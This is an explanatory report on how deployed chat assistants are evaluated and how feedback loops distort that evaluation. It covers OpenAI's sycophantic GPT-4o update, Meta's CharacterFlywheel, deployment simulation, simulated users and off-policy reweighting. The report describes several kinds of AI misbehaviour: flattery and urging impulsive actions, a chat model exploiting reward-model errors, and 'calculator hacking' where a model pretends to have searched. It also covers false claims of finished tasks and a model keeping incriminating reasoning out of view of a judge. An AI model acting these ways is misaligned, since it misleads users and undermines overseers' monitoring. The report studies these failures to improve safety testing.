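OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

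The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its responses were more likely to please users at the expense of their interests. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Tests before release gave mixed evidence. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good, but none in the release process tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares versions on different groups of users, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from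 users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures for such tests, and training had just begun to reward the same ratings. If users prefer agreeable replies, both the training score and the test result rise. Users sometimes rate harmful conversations favourably, so agreement between the score and the test was weak evidence that the model was safe.

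The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Dai and colleagues say public complaints alerted the company, while OpenAI mentions both user feedback and internal signals, but neither account shows which mattered most.

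OpenAI was more certain about what it had done than about why the model changed.

| Claim | How firmly OpenAI makes it |
|---|---|
| Training included a new signal from user ratings | As a fact |
| The release process had no specific test for sycophancy | As a fact |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check | As a belief |
| User ratings amplified the shift | As likely |
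| Memory made sycophancy worse | As something seen in some cases, without evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI could have tested these explanations by training versions that each left out one change and comparing them, but it reported no such comparison. The case is therefore good evidence that the release process missed a serious fault, but weaker evidence that training on ratings caused the fault.

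Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. But volunteers may differ from ordinary users, and a sycophancy test won't catch a kind of fault that nobody has identified yet.

Tests can also fall behind changes in how people use a product. OpenAI said that people were seeking deeply personal advice from ChatGPT much more often than they had a year earlier. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit posts, which mentioned therapy, companionship and emotional support more often after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The posts can't show how common these uses were, but the trend was visible almost in real time and could have prompted better tests before the April update.

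### What Meta learned from user signals

Meta ran a similar loop through 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team used conversations with each version to train the next. The team trained reward models to predict which replies people would prefer, then used those models to train the chat model. The results show how a training score can rise while the outcome it is supposed to predict gets worse. They don't show whether users were better off, because the goal was engagement.

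This happened with version 12. The team measured a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old one's. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% on user traffic, where successful versions had win rates of 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% on internal traffic from staff and contractors.

In a seven-day A/B test, version 12 barely changed the share of days on which people engaged with the characters (+0.05%) and reduced the amount of engagement among those who used them by 2.9%. The previous version had increased that amount by 18.2%. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had overfitted, meaning that training had exploited errors in the reward model instead of improving the conversations.

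Meta keeps the conversations it uses for offline tests separate from those it uses for training. This doesn't fully protect the tests, because the reward models that guide training also help score the tests. A version can therefore score higher because of a mistake in a reward model, even on conversations that version wasn't trained on.

The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. Engagement rose again in versions 13 to 15, but the team had also changed its data and its instructions to annotators, partly because version 12 used too many emojis. One clear failure is also little evidence for an exact threshold.

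Meta separately trained models to predict users' reactions, such as whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Four biases made these predictions unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning.

| Source of bias | What the team observed | What training may encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users often skip rating a clarifying question and rate the final answer | Long answers in place of useful questions |
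| Conversation endings | Users often give a thumbs-up as they say goodbye, when flattery is common | Flattery |
| Task mix | The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between tasks, such as romantic role play and image generation | Scores that reflect the task more than the reply |
| Earlier turns | Reward models give too much weight to satisfaction expressed earlier in the conversation | Credit for a poor reply that follows good ones |

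The first bias could discourage an assistant from asking whether a user wants to delete cells or whole rows. In one of OpenAI's examples, that question would have prevented the data loss. Nie and colleagues don't say how large any of the biases were. They kept two signals, continued conversation and thumbs-up, as extra scores for choosing example replies to train on, but didn't directly reward the chat model for either.

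Earlier replies can also influence the next version without any user reaction. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so it couldn't reward them directly. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They attribute this to the chat model copying the style of earlier turns in its training conversations. They don't report a comparison run with emojis removed from those turns, so the reward model may instead have given higher scores to a warm tone that tends to come with emojis.

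Companies have a reason to keep using recent conversations despite these risks. When Meta trained the same starting model on prompts from either its latest version or earlier ones, the latest prompts led to 10.6% more engagement among active users.

### When records decide where to look

Alerts can create a feedback loop even if nobody retrains the assistant. In predictive policing, the classic example, police use software to choose where to patrol based on past crime records, and they add the crimes they discover to those records. They may then keep returning to the same neighbourhood whatever its true crime rate.

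In an invented example, two districts have the same amount of crime, but past policing has left 60 records in district A and 40 in district B. The software assigns the next 100 patrols in the same proportions, and each patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime. The table shows one allocation cycle, with and without a correction that randomly discards some of the new records.

| | District A | District B |
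|---|---|---|
| Existing records | 60 | 40 |
| Patrols | 60 | 40 |
| Crimes discovered | 6 | 4 |
| Total records without correction | 66 | 44 |
| Chance of keeping each new record | 40% | 60% |
| New records kept | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Total records with correction | 62.4 | 42.4 |

Without the correction, district A still has 60% of the records, so the new data appear to confirm the original allocation. If a patrol had a 12% chance of discovering a crime in A and a 10% chance in B, A's share would keep rising until it received almost every patrol, whereas allocating patrols in proportion to these chances would give it only 54.5%.

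The correction keeps each new record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Discoveries in the heavily patrolled district therefore count for less, as they would if an analyst divided each one by its review probability. When the districts have equal crime, A's share of patrols falls to 59.5% after one cycle and eventually approaches 50%. With the 12% and 10% discovery rates, the share approaches 54.5%.

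Crimes that residents report also slow the loop, because they don't depend on where the software sends patrols. Suppose residents report six crimes in A and five in B for every 100 patrols. With the unequal discovery rates and no correction, A's share would settle at about 59%, which is still too high.

The correction discards 5.2 of the ten new records in the table. It also requires some patrols in both districts and assumes that patrols in each are equally good at noticing crime. The same conditions apply to a company that assigns reviewers according to past failures. If the company sends most of its reviewers to medical conversations because of last year's faults, a detector trained on their findings may become better at flagging medical faults while errors about leases remain unnoticed.

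### When a successful warning looks unnecessary

Suppose that 10% of tenants who ask about notice periods lose money, and that a warning to check the lease reduces this to 2%. A risk model trained on the new outcomes would predict a 2% risk for these questions. If the company shows warnings only where the predicted risk exceeds 5%, the next version will omit this warning, and the share of these tenants who lose money will return to 10%.

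*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this problem with a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases. An analyst who later refits the score to early-pregnancy measurements and final outcomes may underestimate how much risk the warning signs indicate.

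Repeatedly updating a model can make its predictions unstable. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows that successive scores may settle at a value that accounts for their own effect, or alternate indefinitely between two values. Suppose a group of patients has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat everyone whose score is above 30%. The first score is 50%, so doctors treat everyone, and the updated score is 10%. Doctors then treat nobody, so the next score is 50% again.

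A gentler response can produce a stable score that is still misleading. If doctors treat a share of patients equal to the score, successive scores are 50%, 30%, 38% and 34.8%, and they settle at about 35.7%. This matches the risk when doctors use the score, but it understates the 50% risk that patients face without treatment. Kehrenberg and colleagues make the general point that a stable model is the best one for the data that results from its own use, but another model might do better on the data that would result from using that model instead.

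Retraining can also reinforce a mistaken warning. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict whether a patient will die. If a high predicted risk leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of it, and the next model will be trained on that death as if the prediction had been right.

Retraining on more historical data helps in some cases. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, cites a study of feedback loops in which retraining on the full historical data was more robust than updating on recent data alone. But Liley and colleagues point out that an analyst may not be able to tell whether an old model has become inaccurate because the population changed or because doctors acted on its predictions.

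Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues instead propose a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates the score. Doctors treat them according to best practice, and analysts train the next score on these patients' outcomes. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace this group, since doctors may have had good reasons not to treat them.

People in the holdout set lose the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that this can still be the more ethical choice, because the alternatives make predictions less accurate for everyone. Under their assumptions, total harm grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the population size. At that rate, a population eight times as large would have four times the total harm, or half the harm per person. But this argument concerns only total harm and doesn't settle whether some patients should bear extra risk for the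 benefit of others.

### How to break the loops

A company can keep some conversations out of training and use them only for evaluation. It should assign all of a user's conversations to either training or evaluation, because they often contain similar requests. It should also score the evaluation conversations with a judge that didn't guide training. The test still becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a team tries ten equally good versions and each score has an independent standard error of one percentage point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The company can avoid this by testing the chosen version on a final set that nobody opens until the choice is made, but those conversations can't be used to improve the model, and they become less representative as users change.

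Judges become outdated too. One of Meta's reward models, trained on data up to November 2024, picked the reply that annotators preferred in only 54.6% of live-chat comparisons from late December (chance would give 50%). A newer version trained on the December data reached 66.9%. Updating a judge can improve its accuracy, but makes its results harder to compare with older ones.

For that reason, every label needs a record of the definition and judge that produced it. Suppose the measured fault rate rises from 4% in April to 6% in May, when the company introduces a new judge. If the new judge finds faults in 5.8% of the April conversations, then 1.8 points of the two-point rise come from the change of judge. This check requires the company to keep old transcripts and label some of them twice. It can't correct a definition that was wrong from the start. If the rules don't mention sycophancy,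 a company could apply them for years and never count it.

To interpret outcomes after an intervention, the company needs to record each conversation's model version, system prompt, and any warning or filter, and whether an alert led someone to act. Without these records, an analyst couldn't tell whether complaints from the last days of April 2025 concerned OpenAI's new model, the same model with revised instructions, or the earlier version it restored. Detailed records take storage and may expose private information, and they often miss what people do outside the product, such as checking a lease after reading a warning. Even a complete record can't show what would have happened without the intervention.

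The company also needs labels collected independently of alerts. It can get these by having people review randomly chosen conversations, ideally without seeing whether a detector flagged them. One reviewer may not be enough for subtle faults. When Nie and colleagues tested a reward model against one annotator's choices, its accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training. On the comparisons where three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. Using three reviewers costs more, though, and keeping only unanimous cases excludes the disputed ones, which may include the harms that are hardest to recognise.

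Reviewing cases at random corrects for bias in which cases a company checks, but it can't remove an intervention's effect on the outcome. A random sample of tenants who saw the lease warning would still show a 2% loss rate. To learn that the rate would be 10% without the warning, the company would have to withhold the warning from some tenants, who would face the higher risk.

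## Can replaying logged conversations isolate a model's own faults?

Withholding a warning or trying a new model exposes real people to risk. A company can learn something without that risk through replay, which means regenerating a response from a logged prefix after changing the model or part of the history. If two models answer the same logged prefixes under the same conditions, any consistent difference in their fault rates comes from the models, because the users, requests and earlier replies are identical.

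This comparison estimates the direct effect on faults. It doesn't give either model's fresh fault rate, because some prefixes already contain faults from the model in use at the time. Suppose a company replays the tenant's request for a letter with a new model. If the new model copies the wrong date from the transcript, a judge will mark the letter as faulty, even though the new model might have read the lease correctly itself. The company can get closer to the fresh fault rate by replaying only prefixes whose earlier replies were sound. Opening messages are the simplest case because no reply precedes them.

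### How OpenAI simulates a release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a replay method that OpenAI uses to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The method, called Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
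2. Have the candidate model write the next reply in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the list of categories and the judge model's instructions, then measure how often each category occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge and instructions to the new model's real conversations, and compare the results with the forecast.

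The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 come from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all in their "Thinking" versions. All the conversations come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excludes temporary chats, conversations by OpenAI staff, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and the interface for outside developers. The tenant's conversation could be in the sample because she pasted in the text of her lease instead of uploading it as a file.

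The forecast for GPT-5.4 covered 20 categories, eleven for prohibited or sensitive content, such as harassment, and nine for misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. An honest misreading of a lease would probably fall into none of them. Even "fabricated facts" applies only when the model's own reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled only the last reply in each conversation, so the results are rates of faulty replies and don't measure harm.

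Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the results, but not entirely before deployment. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two errors in its analysis, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was.

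### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses challenging prompts, which are real requests that earlier models handled badly. The other assumes each rate will stay the same as under the previous model.

| Test | Simulation | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 (challenging prompts) |
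| Right direction, smaller changes | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 (challenging prompts) |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's rate, prohibited content | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 (challenging prompts) |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's rate, changes of at least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 (previous rate) |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's rate, smaller changes | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 (previous rate) |

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of nearly every large change, but only four of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4, the one release with blinded forecasts. The forecasts for the other nine were retrospective. Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were ties on extremism, where no model failed a test prompt and the method therefore predicted no change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such prompts don't represent average traffic, because OpenAI chose them for being difficult.

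The direction of a change is also easier to forecast than an actual rate. The direction test compares two simulated rates, one for each model, so a distortion that affects both equally cancels out, whereas it remains in a forecast of the actual rate.

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 10 as equal to a rise from 10 to 100. Almost any forecast would correlate well with the actual rates, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88, while using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87.

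In Williams and colleagues' preregistered test, the simulation had no overall advantage over assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its better record on large changes makes it look more useful than it is, because assuming no change is bound to do badly where a rate changed a lot, and a team deciding on a release has only the forecasts and can't know which rates those will be. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from the previous model's rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of them were right about the direction of the change, and the other three were for a fall when the rate actually rose.

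The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a team that relied on the forecast would have expected the problem to fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled. The median error was much smaller, a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

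The search for unlisted misbehaviour has succeeded once so far, with calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. An audit of simulated replies would have found it before release, but the researchers ran that audit afterwards. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that any new kind occurs at most about once in 35,000 replies, assuming the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. Calculator hacking is weak evidence for that assumption because it is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

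Real prefixes have a clear advantage over invented test questions, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of simulated ones and 99% to 100% of traditional evaluations as tests.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because the new model will face different conversations from those replayed. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by comparing three rates for GPT-5.4. The figures below are invented.

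| Rate for GPT-5.4 | Source of the prefixes | Environment | Faults per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Conversations with GPT-5.2 | Replay | 12 |
| Replay of its own conversations | Conversations with GPT-5.4 | Replay | 10 |
| Production | Conversations with GPT-5.4 | Real product | 30 |

The last two rows use the same model and the same source of prefixes, so the difference between them is the environment error, which here makes the replayed rate too low by a factor of three. The first two rows differ only in their prefixes, so the difference between them is the prefix error, which makes the forecast too high by a factor of 1.2. The two errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast too low by a factor of 2.5.

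In the real data, environment error accounted for most of the largest misses, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Tools cause a more lasting problem, because a web page may have changed since the original conversation, or a search that failed then may work now. Calculator hacking is a misuse of the browser tool, so its rate could be especially sensitive to how that tool works in the replay.

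Tools matter even more for agents, which may call them hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. The researchers instead had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared pairs of real and simulated runs. It mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without these aids and in 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Since the same model imitated the tools and judged the result, it may have missed its own mistakes.

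OpenAI later used more than 54,000 such tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour. But Astra is also less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's misbehaviour was harder for the judge to detect.

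### Does a small prefix error mean that carry-over is small?

Prefix error measures how much two models' conversations differ, so a modest prefix error doesn't show that earlier replies have little influence on later ones. If GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 made the same mistakes and users reacted to both in the same way, their prefixes would be alike and there would be no prefix error, even if earlier mistakes caused many of the later ones.

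Even when the models differ, strong carry-over may produce only a moderate prefix error. In the earlier five-turn example, a reply had a 2% chance of being faulty after a sound reply and a 60% chance after a faulty one. Suppose a new model halves the 2% but leaves the 60% unchanged. It would produce about 89 faults per 1,000 of its own conversations. A replay would forecast about 128, or 1.4 times the true figure, because the old model's prefixes contain more faults for the new model to repeat.

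Replay can also make a new model look better than it is if the model has a rare fault that the old one never had. The old prefixes contain no examples of the fault, so replay counts only faults that arise without an earlier one. If each fault leads to another on the next turn 60% of the time, the real rate over five turns will be about 1.8 times the forecast. Errors of 1.4 and 1.8 times are both within the factor of 2.5 that Williams and colleagues found, although carry-over in these examples is very strong.

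The prefixes also differed for reasons unrelated to the models. The GPT-5.2 conversations ran from 11 December to 31 January, and the GPT-5.4 ones from 12 to 26 March. Holidays, exams or news may have changed what people asked, which could add to the new model's effect or hide it. In a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within a single deployment than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's instructions during those periods. Williams and colleagues conclude that using the most recent conversations would probably reduce prefix error, but warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a large change in what models can do.

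Deployment Simulation regenerates only one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to that reply or what the model would do next. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but they give no figures. This is only weak evidence against later failures depending on earlier outputs, because an unrealistic environment would distort every extra turn and could hide any benefit. OpenAI still lists multi-turn simulation as a possible way to make the method more realistic.

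### Replay for outside evaluators

People outside an AI company rarely have access to its users' conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether the public WildChat dataset can be used instead. Five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. A judge model checked these replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the resulting rates with those from real ChatGPT traffic.

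The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The estimates are precise enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but not to tell whether a particular problem doubled. In the related analysis by Williams and colleagues, which covered three models, estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent OpenAI data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less often were correct in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance.

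Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. Accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, where the reasoning may be the only sign that the model doubted an answer it gave confidently.

WildChat was least useful for six categories related to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. This is because it comes from a time when few people used chat assistants as agents, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these six categories were about 37 times those in the others. The size of the gap is uncertain, because that figure can't be on the same scale as the 3.6-times average, which includes the six categories.

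Short conversations also have few later replies for earlier faults to affect. Replaying WildChat therefore gives more evidence about how a model answers from a fairly clean start than about how it behaves after several mistakes. This is partly an advantage for an evaluator who wants something close to the fresh fault rate.

A public dataset also lets evaluators give models from different companies the same prefixes. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies and 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated alignment tests, and their ranking was almost identical under both methods. The judge was an OpenAI model, so it might have favoured OpenAI's models. Using another judge barely changed the ranking, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

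### Simulated users

To follow carry-over beyond one reply, an evaluator needs to know what the user would write next. Turn Surgery, the method of Li and colleagues, regenerates later replies but repeats the user's recorded messages, which may not fit the new replies. A language model that plays the user can respond to each new reply.

Evaluators often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as one who gets frustrated easily. A common approach is to have a model label each user after reading the complete conversation, then train a simulator to write messages that fit the label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this builds the old assistant's behaviour into the simulated users. A user may have been labelled "frustrated" because the old assistant gave bad answers, but the simulator will produce a frustrated user even when a new assistant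 answers perfectly. The paper calls this look-ahead bias because the label contains information about what happened later in the conversation.

In one example, an assistant recommends one of two products. Customers buy the better product 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the worse one 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half the logged conversations ended in a purchase, and a simulator trained on those conversations learns to simulate a purchase half the time. A new assistant that always recommends the better product should sell in 80% of conversations, but in the simulation it still sells in 50%.

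The same bias could hide a change in harm. If 5% of tenants in the old logs lost money and the simulator learned to treat losing money as a trait of the user, about 5% of simulated tenants would lose money whatever the new assistant told them.

The error also grows with the length of the conversation, because each simulated message reflects expectations about the wrong assistant. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the variance of the ratio between the real and simulated probabilities of a conversation grows at least geometrically with the number of turns. They propose three remedies:

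- Use only traits that were fixed before the conversation, such as the user's goal or knowledge of the subject.
- Update the user's mood and aims at each turn, using only what has happened so far.
- Give the simulator a description of the new assistant, such as its system prompt.

Tests of the last two remedies used conversations about buying shoes, with four assistants that the simulators hadn't seen in training. Real users wrote 11.7 words per message to one extremely brief assistant, while the standard simulator wrote 25.4 and expressed negative feelings about twice as often as the real users. A simulator with both remedies wrote 11.8 words and closely matched the real users' mood. In conversations of six or more turns, the variance in how much the standard simulator wrote was 7.2 times that of real users, compared with 1.07 times for the improved simulator.

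The results on WildChat were less convincing. Real conversations had 4.3 turns on average, compared with 7.4 for a simulator trained on labels from complete conversations and 4.8 for one that updated the user's state at each turn. But real users refined their requests step by step in 48% of conversations, while both simulators did so in about 30%.

That shortfall matters for monitoring because users' follow-ups determine how long an error lasts. In the five-turn example, the system produced 177 faults per 1,000 conversations when users corrected half of its errors. If simulated users corrected only a quarter of them, the forecast would be about 199, even if the simulation were otherwise perfect. A simulator should therefore match how often real users correct errors, as well as the length and tone of their messages.

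Correcting individual messages may not be enough to make a whole conversation realistic. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a checking model flagged 43% of 1,272 messages from a simulated user, and another step rewrote nearly all of the flagged messages, 536 in total. Rewriting reduced the number of defects in 167 messages, increased it in 37 and left it unchanged in 332. The quality of complete dialogues improved only slightly.

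### Reweighting real conversations

Reweighting avoids invented users. An analyst keeps the old conversations and their real outcomes, but gives more weight to those the new system would have been more likely to produce. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation, where a policy is a system's rule for choosing what to do.

Suppose an assistant asks a clarifying question in 20% of conversations, and 1% of those lead to harm. It answers immediately in the other 80%, and 5% of those lead to harm. The overall rate is 4.2%. A new version would ask the question 40% of the time, so conversations with a question get a weight of 40/20, or 2, and the rest get 60/80, or 0.75. The estimated rate of harm for the new version is

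0.20 × 2 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.75 × 5% = 3.4%.

This works if the old assistant's choice didn't depend on how risky the conversation was, or if the analyst accounts for whatever it did depend on. For instance, if the old assistant asked questions mainly when requests were simple, the lower rate of harm would reflect the simpler requests rather than the questions.

For a conversation with several turns, the analyst multiplies the ratios:

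weight = (new probability ÷ old probability at turn 1) × … × (new probability ÷ old probability at turn T).

The formula omits the users' messages because it assumes that people respond the same way to the same conversation history, whichever system wrote the replies. That assumption could fail if months of good answers from the new system made users less likely to check its output.

Small differences at each turn multiply over a conversation. Suppose the old assistant gives two kinds of reply equally often, and the new one gives the first kind 60% of the time. The ratio for the first kind is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. A conversation with 20 such replies in a row has a weight of 1.2²⁰, or about 38, so it counts as much as 38 conversations with a weight of 1. The last two columns below show how many equally weighted conversations would give about the same precision as 1,000 reweighted ones.

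| Turns | Weight if every ratio is 1.2 | New system splits its choices 60/40 | New system splits its choices 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 962 | 735 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 822 | 215 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 676 | 46 |
| 20 | 38 | 456 | 2 |

Long conversations are still useful with a 60/40 split, but with an 80/20 split, a thousand 20-turn conversations provide about as much information as two. Analysts often cap the largest weights to make the estimate steadier, but this biases it towards the old system's results.

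The problem is far worse for ordinary text, because a language model chooses each reply piece by piece. If the new model were 1.2 times as likely as the old one to choose each of the 100 pieces in a short reply, that reply alone would have a weight of about 83 million. Reweighting is therefore practical mainly for a few broad decisions, such as whether to search the web or ask a question.

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) applied this method to two decisions by an AI health coach: which tool to use, if any, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. Seven students had 350 exchanges with the coach and rated 280 of its replies. The researchers estimated how different rules for making these decisions would have performed, using a score that combined users' ratings, tool success and engagement.

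Always using a tool had the highest estimated score, 0.304, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.001 to 0.524. Never using a tool scored 0.044, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.198. The intervals overlap, so the data don't clearly show which rule is better. The ranking also depends on the scoring method, since always using a tool came last of the four rules on a simpler score that left out users' ratings.

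These intervals are wide even though Ozolcer and Bae didn't multiply weights across turns. They treated each turn as a separate decision and made no claim about the value of a rule over a whole conversation. The coach hadn't stored the probability of each choice, so they estimated it from the log. They capped the weights at 50, but very few reached the cap.

The averages may also hide harm to some users. Always using a tool appeared to make people with low health literacy and high confidence much less satisfied. But the study divided seven people into four groups, so at least one group had at most one member. Such differences are worth checking for in a larger study, but this one is too small to tell us much about how common they are.

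As with random review, the estimates are more reliable if the company stores each probability at the time. Weighting can't help with choices the assistant never makes. If the assistant has never told tenants to check the lease themselves, no logged conversation shows how they would react, and the company would have to try that advice on real users to find out.

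## When is a randomised comparison needed?

Suppose a company releases a new version of its assistant, and the share of users who suffer harm in a month rises from 1% to 1.2%. The release may have caused all of the rise, part of it or none. To find the release's total effect, including any changes it causes in users' behaviour, the company needs to know how much harm the same users would have suffered that month with the old version. Nobody can observe that, but if the company chooses at random who receives each version, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, and the group with the old version will provide a good estimate.

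### Why timing and usage mislead

Comparing the months before and after a release also measures the effect of everything else that changed, such as the questions people ask. If harm also rose to 1.15% among randomly chosen users who kept the old version, the release would account for only a quarter of the rise.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models over repeated sessions, found that several measures changed in the same direction and by similar amounts in every group. Researchers who compared only one group before and after could have attributed these changes to that group's version of the model.

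Comparing heavy users with light ones has a different problem, because how much people use an assistant depends partly on how it behaves. In the invented example below, a company randomly assigns 1,000 people to each version of an assistant.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Light users | 800 | 500 |
| Harms among light users (1%) | 8 | 5 |
| Heavy users | 200 | 500 |
| Harms among heavy users (5%) | 10 | 25 |
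| All harms | 18 | 30 |

The new version turned 300 light users into heavy users, and its group suffered 12 more harms. An analyst who compared light users with light users, and heavy users with heavy users, would miss this increase because the harm rates were the same under both versions, at 1% for light users and 5% for heavy users. The difference between those two rates does not show how heavy use affects a person, since people already in difficulty may use the assistant more often.

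### What to randomise

A company can choose the version at random for each turn, conversation, user or group of connected users. Larger units capture more carry-over, but there are fewer of them.

| Unit | Carry-over it captures | How the two versions can contaminate each other |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | Little beyond the reply itself | Each version continues conversations that contain the other's faults |
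| Conversation | Errors and corrections within the conversation | Trust, habits and stored memories pass between a user's conversations |
| User | Changes in one person's trust, habits and willingness to stay | Users share answers and documents with people in the other group |
| Connected group, such as a team or household | Effects that pass between its members | Members deal with people outside the group |

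In the earlier five-turn example, 2% of replies were faulty after a sound reply and 60% after a faulty one. Suppose a new version raises the 2% to 4% and leaves the 60% unchanged. If each version handled whole conversations, the new one would produce about 345 faults per 1,000 conversations and the old one 177. If a coin toss picked the version at every turn, both versions would be replying after the same mix of sound and faulty replies. The new version's fault rate would be 1.9 percentage points higher, or 96 extra faults per 1,000 conversations instead of nearly 170.

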